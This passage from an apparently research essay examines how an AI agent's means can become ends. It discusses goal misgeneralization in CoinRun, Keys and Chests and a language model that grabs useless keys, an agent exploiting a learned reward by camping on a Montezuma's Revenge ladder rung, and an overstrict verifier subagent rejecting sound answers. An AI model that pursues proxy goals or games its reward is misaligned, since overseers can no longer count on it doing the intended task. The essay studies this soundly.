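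The agents could see the whole grid, so the short-episode agent had the information it needed to stop but had never needed to use it. However, longer episodes would probably also train away a real attachment to shields, so their success as a remedy doesn't rule one out. Shah and colleagues call a goal "misgeneralized" if it fits the agent's behaviour in the new situation, whether or not the network represents that goal, and they don't claim that the agent was attached to shields.

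In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and its losses mounted. Its inputs included its past reward, so in this case the agent too had evidence that following was failing. But following had worked throughout training, so the agent had presumably never had to treat a loss as a reason to stop.

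Their example with a language model shows how narrow such a gap can be. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. With no unknowns, it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question. It is hard to describe this as valuing questions for their own sake, because the model normally stopped asking when it had what it needed.

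### An actor and a critic with different proxies

Even if an agent does value a useless means, it isn't obvious where to look for that value. Langosco and colleagues' agents each have an actor and a critic, which share the network that processes the screen image. In CoinRun, where the training levels always had the coin by the wall at the right end, the actor and critic learned different proxies for the coin.

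Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall. As described earlier, the agent ran through the wall every time. If the actor had been seeking the states that the critic rated highest, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back.

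During training, an agent near the wall was about to get the coin, so the critic's high estimate there was an accurate prediction. It needn't mean that anything in the network valued the wall. For the same reason, a high estimate beside a useless key wouldn't show that the Keys and Chests agent valued keys. Langosco and colleagues made this comparison only in CoinRun. Repeating it in Keys and Chests would require checking whether the actor's choices follow the estimates.

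### Training with surplus keys

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. Keys and Chests seems to need a larger share of altered levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Under standard training, agents kept favouring keys unless at least about 10% of the levels had more keys than chests.

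It is therefore too strong to say that training "never required" the lesson. At 1%, training did sometimes penalise the agent for collecting too many keys, but too rarely to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Standard training optimises for the highest average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the two goals, an agent that fails completely on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce such an agent, though the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

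The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. A second program, the adversary, chooses training levels where the regret is high. If the agent wastes time on surplus keys, the adversary gives it more levels with surplus keys. In the ideal case, training brings the worst-case regret within some small amount of its minimum, and the agent's return on any mixture of levels is then within that same amount of the best possible.

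In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible return. One method uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This works badly in Keys and Chests, because an agent rarely does well by luck when there are only three chests. The estimated return is then too low, so the estimated regret is too small, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. One regret-based method did worse than standard training for this reason. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the same method the true best return, it prevented the failure at every nonzero proportion of surplus-key levels they tested.

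### A language model and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested one agent on grids where the key was useful and on grids where it was useless. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, which received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model took the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, it took the key in 17% of runs and reached the goal in 98.9%.

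The drop from 100% to 17% shows strong upstream sensitivity. If the model had pursued the key mainly for its own sake, removing the door should have made little difference. Some attraction to the key may have remained, but it was small. Without the door, 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal. Of the non-optimal moves, 75% went towards the key, which is only about 2% of all moves. Even a model making random mistakes might move towards the key about half the time, because on open ground two of the four directions usually bring an agent closer to a given square.

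Arghal and colleagues also built grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model indifferent to the key would do so about half the time, and with 100 runs the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the model may have favoured that side of the grid anyway. The experimenters ran the same grids without the key but don't report how often the model took the same path. The model reached the goal in 75.5% of runs without the key and 71.4% with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

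Taking the key had no downside on this grid, so even a very slight preference for it could have been enough to produce this behaviour. Similarly, an earlier worker valued the right end at only 0.1 and still obeyed "left end". A weak preference affects behaviour only when little else is at stake.

The prompt may also have caused some of the attraction to the key. It explained that keys can unlock doors, included a note labeled "Important" that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and illustrated the format with a grid that contained both. It also said that the key is needed if a door blocks the path, and it asked for the fewest possible steps. These last two instructions imply that the agent should ignore a useless key, but a model that overlooked them might have treated the key as part of the task. The other explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the model associates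 keys with progress in games. Removing the passage about keys, or renaming the key as an object with no such associations, could separate the two explanations.

Their probes don't settle the question either. They trained the probes to reconstruct the grid square by square from the model's activations. The better type, a small neural network, identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it located the goal to within two squares even on the largest grids. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a competing goal.

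The probes could label a square only as the agent, the goal, a wall, open ground or padding outside the grid. With no label for a key, they couldn't detect whether the model represented the useless key as a destination. They might still be informative on the grids with keys. If the decoded goal moved towards the key in the runs where the model went to get it, the key might have been serving as a temporary goal.

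The model wrote out some reasoning before each move. The probes' reconstruction accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model apparently made much of its decision during the reasoning, so reading that text in the runs where it took the useless key would be an easy additional check.

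Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, though patching all layers at once could. Finding and editing a weak attraction to a key would probably be even harder.

### When the reward function credits the means

The reward functions in the games above gave no credit for the means, but Marklund and colleagues study what happens when one does. In their three-state example, described earlier, each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε, and the agent then passes through the means state to an end state worth M.

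Suppose the reward function gives the agent a credit of h for each step at the means. Staying there earns h per step. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns h + M, so staying is better if

h > εM/(1 + ε)

For M = 100, the threshold falls quickly as the end becomes harder to reach again:

| ε | Average steps in a full round | Credit above which staying is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
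| 1/10 | 12 | 9.09 |
| 1/15 | 17 | 6.25 |
| 1/100 | 102 | 0.99 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,002 | 0.10 |

Marklund and colleagues use a credit of M/20, which is 5 here. This keeps the agent at the means if ε is below 1/19, so it would work in the last two rows but not the first two. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, mixing just over 2% of value into the reward function is also enough to keep the agent there. This corresponds to a β, which they call the degree of conflation, of just over 0.02.

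This credit can arise without anyone adding it deliberately. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, on the assumption that they choose the clip containing more reward. *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. Neither clip reaches the treasure, but people prefer the one where the robot gets closer. The learned reward function then assigns reward to being closer in itself.

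Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant, in the extreme case where the clips are single moves from the same state and people judge them by the long-term value of where they lead. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, and the common state set to 0, the learned reward is about 97.1 for the means, whose true reward is −1, and about 99.0 for the end. Under the learned reward, staying at the means earns about 97.1 per step, while full rounds earn about 1.9.

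The same pattern appears in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect reward on the rung indefinitely, but completing the level would have ended the game and the reward.

The top rung was already an end in the learned reward function, so the agent that stayed there was doing what its training favoured. This is therefore not terminalization. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the agent learned to pursue useless keys even though the reward function was correct.

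Correcting the reward function would help distinguish the two. Marklund and colleagues take the ladder from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which reports that agents persistently exploited learned rewards only when people had stopped giving feedback. When feedback continued, agents evidently didn't stay attached to such places for long. But the feedback also retrained the agents, so it could have removed an attachment in the network as well as the error in the reward function. A cleaner test would be to train an agent until it stays on the rung, correct the reward function, and measure how long the agent takes to learn to leave. That time could then be compared with the time taken by an agent that climbs equally well but never received credit for the rung.

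### The three properties in each case

The table shows how the three properties apply to the means in each case. Most of the agents received no command, so command dependence often can't be tested.

| Means | Command dependence | Upstream sensitivity | Outcome dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus keys in Keys and Chests | No command to change | Little or none | Mixed: the agent finds keys in new mazes but also chases keys it already holds |
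| Shields without monsters | No command to change | Partial after short episodes, nearly full after longer ones | Not tested |
| Following the wrong partner | No command to change | None seen | Not tested |
| Gopher's questions | Not tested | Partial: it asks for missing values, but also asks when none are missing | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B's key | Not tested | Strong but incomplete | Not tested |
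| Top rung of the ladder | No command to change | Not tested, because the ladder was still useful | Not tested |

Keys and Chests comes closest to terminalization, mainly because the agent could find its way to useless keys in mazes it had never seen. Experimenters could easily add the missing tests by removing the display of carried keys, blocking the short route to a useless key and lengthening the remaining route step by step. An agent that values keys should go round the barrier, while one that only moves towards the sight of a key should get stuck there. If the agent does go round, the longest detour it accepts while a chest is within reach would roughly measure how much it values a useless key.

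## Whether a feudal worker is a fair model of an undivided network

A reward-blind worker and the Keys and Chests agent can both pursue something useless. The worker's designer hid the task reward from it, whereas the agent learned from that reward and still went after spare keys. Feudal workers are easier to experiment on because they receive their goals through a separate input, or command port, that an experimenter can overwrite. Whether the results also hold for an undivided network depends on how closely the worker's blindness to reward resembles the agent's, and on whether the undivided network has something like a command port.

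### Blindness between updates

Even a network that learns from the task reward doesn't learn from it directly at every step. In agents with an actor and a critic, the critic's value estimates, V, stand in for it. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, a common training signal for the actor is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. On a step without reward, r is zero, so δ comes entirely from the critic's estimates.

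Suppose an agent without commands has learned to walk to the right end of the corridor for a task reward of 1, and that episodes stop at either end. With γ = 0.9, the critic's estimates are 0.81 in cell 1, 0.9 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 3. The reward then moves to the left end. On the next walk, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 gives δ = 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so training doesn't discourage it. A step left from cell 2 would have given δ = 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so training would have discouraged a step towards the reward. δ falls to −1 only when the agent enters cell 4 and gets no reward.

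Under this learning rule, the correction then spreads backwards one cell per walk. If the critic closes half the gap at each update, its estimate for cell 3 is 0.5 after that walk. On the following walk, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45, and training starts to discourage that step.

Agents that plan have the same problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, which compares possible plans using a learned predictive model of what will happen and a learned model of the reward. If the reward model is wrong, the agent plans for the wrong outcome. Improving the predictive model could then make matters worse, because the agent would get better at reaching that outcome.

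An undivided network can be blind to a change in the task reward for a while, as the feudal model suggests, but a reward-blind worker stays blind to it however many more walks it takes.

Unlike a pseudo-reward, the critic's estimate also encourages the agent to pass through a state that is a means to reward rather than stay there. If the agent could stand still in cell 3, doing so would give δ = 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, despite the cell's high value. Marklund and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that treating valuable states as rewarding in themselves would merely guide an agent through a task the way a person would do it. Their three-state example shows that this isn't true in general, but in that example value has become part of the reward function. A critic's estimate used as above doesn't have the same effect.

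Once training stops, nothing corrects either system, but the undivided agent may still be less blind to reward than the worker. If the reward had moved often during training and signs had shown its location, the undivided agent would have learned to read the signs and could still do so with frozen weights. As explained earlier, the worker would never have learned to read them.

Ngo and colleagues expect that training will eventually stop, partly because developers commonly stop it today. They also give an example where continued training didn't help in time. An agent learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it learned to leave some to grow back.

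### Skill before success

Dayan and Hinton's lower levels could practise carrying out orders before the agent had found the goal. A single network that starts from scratch, with one reward at the end of a long task, has no such opportunity. However, developers usually first train large networks to predict recorded text or behaviour, and this can teach them to pursue subgoals without any reward.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues trained a network to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a grid in a particular order. The recordings contained no rewards or descriptions of the experts' goals. Linear probes could still decode the expert's current subgoal from the network's activations, and they became more accurate as the expert's movements made its destination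 clearer.

The experimenters then set a task that required visiting twelve squares in order, twice as many as in any of the recordings. Random sampling from the trained network would complete it about once in a million attempts. The network had therefore learned to pursue the parts of the task long before it had a realistic chance of being rewarded for completing it.

In this respect, the feudal model fits modern training well. But the network learned by copying, so its pursuit of a coloured square may be a habit, like the habits of the robot policies.

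### When a useless subgoal is free

In an undivided network, the task reward can shape every weight, including those that handle subgoals. Training might therefore remove any pursuit of a useless subgoal, but how well this works depends on how much the pursuit reduces the reward.

Suppose a gate blocks cell 4 and a bell in cell 3 opens it. Ringing takes one step. Measured from cell 3, ringing the bell and then walking through is worth 0.9, whether or not the gate is already open. If it is open, walking straight through is worth 1, so an agent that always rings loses 0.1. As with surplus keys, the average loss is tiny if such episodes are rare. It is 0.001 if the gate is open one time in a hundred. If ringing takes no time, the loss is zero however often the gate is open, so ringing only when the gate is closed would earn no more task reward.

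A feudal worker with the command "ring the bell" loses nothing in any of these cases, because it gets its pseudo-reward for ringing the bell. Its manager loses reward instead, and can learn to stop giving the command. Training can therefore correct the feudal agent as a whole, just as it can correct an undivided network. This suggests comparing the worker with one part of an undivided network rather than with the whole. Such a part might also escape correction if training can improve the score by changing when the network uses the part instead of what the part does.

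The objection to the feudal model is strongest when an agent would often pursue a subgoal that doesn't help, and would lose a lot of reward by doing so. It is weak for subgoals that are nearly always useful. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources, which many tasks require. Training may consistently reinforce the goal of having resources, and an agent would rarely lose reward by treating it as an end in itself.

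Correcting an agent also needn't make it treat an end as a means again. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network might keep a goal that usually goes with reward and learn narrow exceptions for the cases where it doesn't. An agent penalised for ringing at an open gate could learn "ring unless the gate is open". If the reward then moved to the left end, the agent might still ring at a closed gate, although it no longer needed to go through. It would then pass the test of upstream sensitivity it had trained on but fail a new one.

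They define an internally represented goal as a set of outcomes that a policy consistently favours when it predicts where its behaviour will lead. They add that, read strictly, "consistently" includes cases where the goal isn't useful for anything else, so only terminal goals would count. This strict reading works better for undivided networks than for feudal workers. A reward-blind worker that can plan goes to the commanded end whether or not that is useful, yet one new command can send it the other way.

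### Subgoals with and without a command port

A feudal worker has an input for commands because its designers built one. An undivided network may have nothing similar, and may not divide its work into distinct subgoals. FuN scored lower without a separate training signal for its goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected the goals to become mere internal variables in that case, but the lower scores don't show whether they did.

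*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also describes two common outcomes when an agent jointly learns a set of skills and how to choose between them. Either one skill takes over the whole task, or the agent switches skills at every step. The skills don't correspond to useful subgoals in either case.

Kobayashi and colleagues found something similar, and also a way round it. They froze their trained sequence model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the model's activations halfway through its layers. At each step, the metacontroller mixes its previous instruction z_{t−1} with a new proposal z̃_t:

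z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

A β_t close to 0 keeps the old instruction in force, and a β_t close to 1 replaces it with the new one. The metacontroller was trained to improve the frozen model's predictions of the experts' actions. Nobody labelled the subgoals or marked where they ended, although the metacontroller could look ahead in the recordings during this stage. After training, β_t stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to about 1 when the expert switched subgoals.

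When the experimenters trained both networks together instead, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the very beginning. They later replaced the part that looked ahead with a policy that learned from the task reward. This system learned the long task if the sequence model had been frozen beforehand, but the jointly trained version stayed close to zero success.

These results support part of the objection to the feudal model. The single network represented subgoals without being explicitly trained to, but a clean way of switching between them appeared only after Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a kind of manager on top. This in effect converted an undivided network into a feudal agent. The sequence model was now much like a reward-blind worker, since it took instructions through a port and learned nothing from the task reward.

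In a separate test, they trained one small controller for each labelled subgoal. Activating these controllers in the right order made the frozen model solve new, longer tasks. The controllers worked best in the middle layers, although probes could read the subgoals all the way to the last layer. An investigator who finds a readable subgoal in one layer may therefore need to intervene in a different layer to change it.

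The Sokoban network is a better test of whether subgoals can form in an undivided network, because it learned entirely from the task reward. Taufeeque and colleagues edited its channels for box movements and changed its chosen move 86.3% of the time. They also erased what its 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, so that these channels held only what the network computed at the current step. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the stored contents of the 37 other channels. The network evidently relies on a stored plan, which could in principle go out of date like a cached command.

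Unlike a reward-blind worker, though, this network can drop a step that no longer serves a purpose. If the later part of a path runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along the path and can remove the first push from the plan because the last one can't succeed. One test would be to remove a target partway through a level and count how many steps the network continues to push a box towards it.

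Language models have a more obvious port for commands, the prompt. Sen Sharma and colleagues built a tool that copies the outputs of selected attention heads at one point in a program and inserts them into a second run of the same model. The second prompt asks only what operation is under way, so any information about the program in the model's answer has to come from the inserted activations. The tool describes the next step in words. In the original run, the model keeps looking up its steps in the prompt, so a subgoal that can be read this way may still depend on a command.

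An undivided network can therefore have places where an outsider can redirect its subgoals. But nobody designed these places, and unlike an ordinary feudal worker, the network wasn't trained to respond to changes there. Some attractions may have no such place. Mini and colleagues could strengthen their maze network's attraction to the top-right corner but never found a way to switch it off.

### Steering, hierarchy and management

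Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, offers a different comparison. In what he calls a steered optimizer, people write an algorithm that learns about the world, makes plans and acts. As it runs, a second system sends it rewards or other signals, and it forms goals in response. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with older regions steering the neocortex. For example, someone who tries a new food and loves it then has a goal of eating it again, and may make elaborate plans to do so.

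This resembles terminalization more closely than a feudal command does, because the signal creates a goal that outlasts it. Byrnes also points out that people can resist steering, for example by refusing to try a drug because they know it would make them want more. The corridor worker's table can't do anything like that.

Thomas Kwa's comment on the essay raises a problem for both comparisons. Byrnes likens an optimizer that adopts the aim of its steering system to a hedonist, who wants whatever the brain rewards. Kwa replies that a goal that points outside the optimizer could point to several things, not just to whatever lies immediately behind the reward. For a feudal worker, "obedience" could mean reaching the place the command names, doing what the manager would want if it were better informed, or earning the task reward. All three lead to the right end until the task reward moves. Byrnes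 answers that discussing steered optimizers directly is more productive than arguing about the best analogy, which leaves the ambiguity unresolved.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. The theory would describe both levels with the same kind of object and allow them to have different beliefs and goals. He counts something as an agent if treating it as one helps to predict it, and suggests that an AI might contain smaller agents, such as one tracking helpfulness and another tracking harmlessness. On this view, a feudal agent is a simple case of something that could also exist inside an undivided network.

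The most serious objection in the comments is that a single mind is poorly described as a collection of agents. Its components may have different abilities and tendencies without any of them pursuing a goal. If so, experiments on workers would mislead, because each worker is designed to have its own goal. Another commenter sketches a model in which two players each flip a fair coin. Flipping is each player's best choice against an opponent who might anticipate the move, but no shared goal makes the pair of flips uniquely best. Agency at one level therefore needn't imply agency at the next. The Sokoban channels illustrate the objection well. They make a plan together, but a channel that marks rightward pushes doesn't seem to have a goal of its own.

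Another way to sort goals is by how closely the process pursuing each one is managed. A managing process can cancel or alter the process below it, or rule out some of its options. A means would then be roughly what a closely managed process pursues, and an end what an unmanaged one pursues, with many degrees in between. Any agent that runs several processes has reason to manage them, because a process that continued after its purpose had gone would interfere with the others. The spreading negative activations in the Sokoban network look like this kind of control.

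But how closely an agent is controlled does not determine whether it values something as an end. A dog on a lead may still want the squirrel for its own sake, while an unsupervised person may want money only for what it buys. Management is a better guide to command dependence than to upstream sensitivity. Judging by management would class an obedient worker's goal as a means, even though the worker has no idea what the goal is for.

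### Orchestrators and subagents

Some language-agent systems have nearly the same structure as a feudal agent. An orchestrator divides a job into subtasks and gives each to a subagent, which may be another copy of the same model. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can come to dominate the whole task. In one example, an agent had to identify an actress and then find out something else. Its first search identified her, but it searched for the same film three more times. In another, a verifier kept rejecting answers that the searchers had already delivered, which caused repeated rounds of revision.

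The verifier's behaviour can be explained in feudal terms: its role is to let through only sound answers, and another rejection can serve that role while harming the task. It might also have misjudged the answers through lack of skill. One way to check would be to tell it that the work has to finish now and that the present answer is good enough, then see whether it stops rejecting.

Shen and colleagues trained a supervising model to watch other agents and intervene when they drifted, without changing those agents' weights. A single search agent's average score across seven sets of questions rose from 42.70 to 49.36 out of 100, with slightly less than one intervention per question. A supervisor without this training added only 1.84 points.

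Because the agent's weights stayed the same, the supervisor can't have removed a goal stored in them. The agent must have responded to what it was told, which suggests command dependence. But the gains don't measure how much drift there was, because the supervisor was a stronger model and may have contributed ideas of its own. The same supervisor raised a different agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, from 33.14 to 48.92, almost the first agent's score. It would be surprising if all of that gain came from correcting drift.

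More supervision didn't always help. In a system with five roles, an untrained supervisor that intervened at every handover lowered the average score by 7.14 points and raised the number of agent turns from 9.2 to 24.1 per question. It could send work back for another attempt, so it may have become one more overstrict verifier. After training, the supervisor improved the score by 5.34 points.

Unlike reward-blind workers, these subagents were not trained in this study on a pseudo-reward for their roles. If a subagent doesn't know what its subtask is for, that is usually because the orchestrator left the purpose out of its instructions. The subagent is then like the human helper sent for cocoa, who would turn back on hearing that the oven was broken. A developer who trained each subagent only on success at its own subtask would get much closer to the original feudal design. Some developers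 already do the opposite and train all the agents together on the result of the whole task.

### A worker with something to lose

The table sets the main features of terminalization against an ordinary reward-blind worker.

| Feature of terminalization | Reward-blind worker |
| --- | --- |
| The agent becomes good at pursuing the means before it reaches the end | Yes |
| It pursues the means after the means has become useless | Yes, but it would have done so from the start |
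| It used to stop when the means was useless, and no longer does | No, it never had this sensitivity |
| The goal survives a change of command | Only if training has fixed the goal in the weights |
| The task reward works against useless pursuit | Only through the manager |

The feudal worker is therefore a fair model of how a skill can persist after its purpose is gone, but a poor model of how a means becomes an end, because the worker never treats its goal as a means. A better model of that change would start with a worker that does treat its goal as a means, then remove both the purpose the goal served and the command to pursue it.

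Removing the command port may not be enough. Suppose the manager in the original corridor keeps choosing between the two ends, but the worker can no longer see the choice. A worker with a memory could walk to the more likely end, then try the other if the episode continued. Starting from cell 2, it would reach the second end on its sixth step, for a pseudo-reward worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. This worker is searching for whichever end currently earns the pseudo-reward and isn't attached to either.

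A more useful experiment uses the bell and the gate. The worker first learns from the task reward, with the gate sometimes open and sometimes closed, until it rings only when ringing helps. It can see the gate, and the manager's command, "ring" or "walk on", agrees with what it sees. In the next stage, the gate is always closed, and a pseudo-reward for ringing replaces the task reward. The experimenters hide the command in a growing share of episodes, and eventually in all of them. Then they freeze the worker, open the gate and see whether it still rings.

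If it does, it has lost a sensitivity it once had, which no ordinary reward-blind worker can do. Restoring the command "walk on" would show whether the old port still works. Moving the bell to the second lane would help distinguish a goal from a habit of acting in cell 3. A comparison worker should go through the same second stage, ringing just as often but trained on the task reward instead of the pseudo-reward, because a gate that is always closed could by itself make a worker stop checking the gate.

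Finally, the experimenters would resume training both workers on the task reward alone, with the gate open, so that every ring uses up a step. With the pseudo-reward gone, a worker that rang only to earn it should stop as training changes its policy. If the worker that had been rewarded for ringing took much longer to stop than the comparison worker, practice alone couldn't explain the difference.
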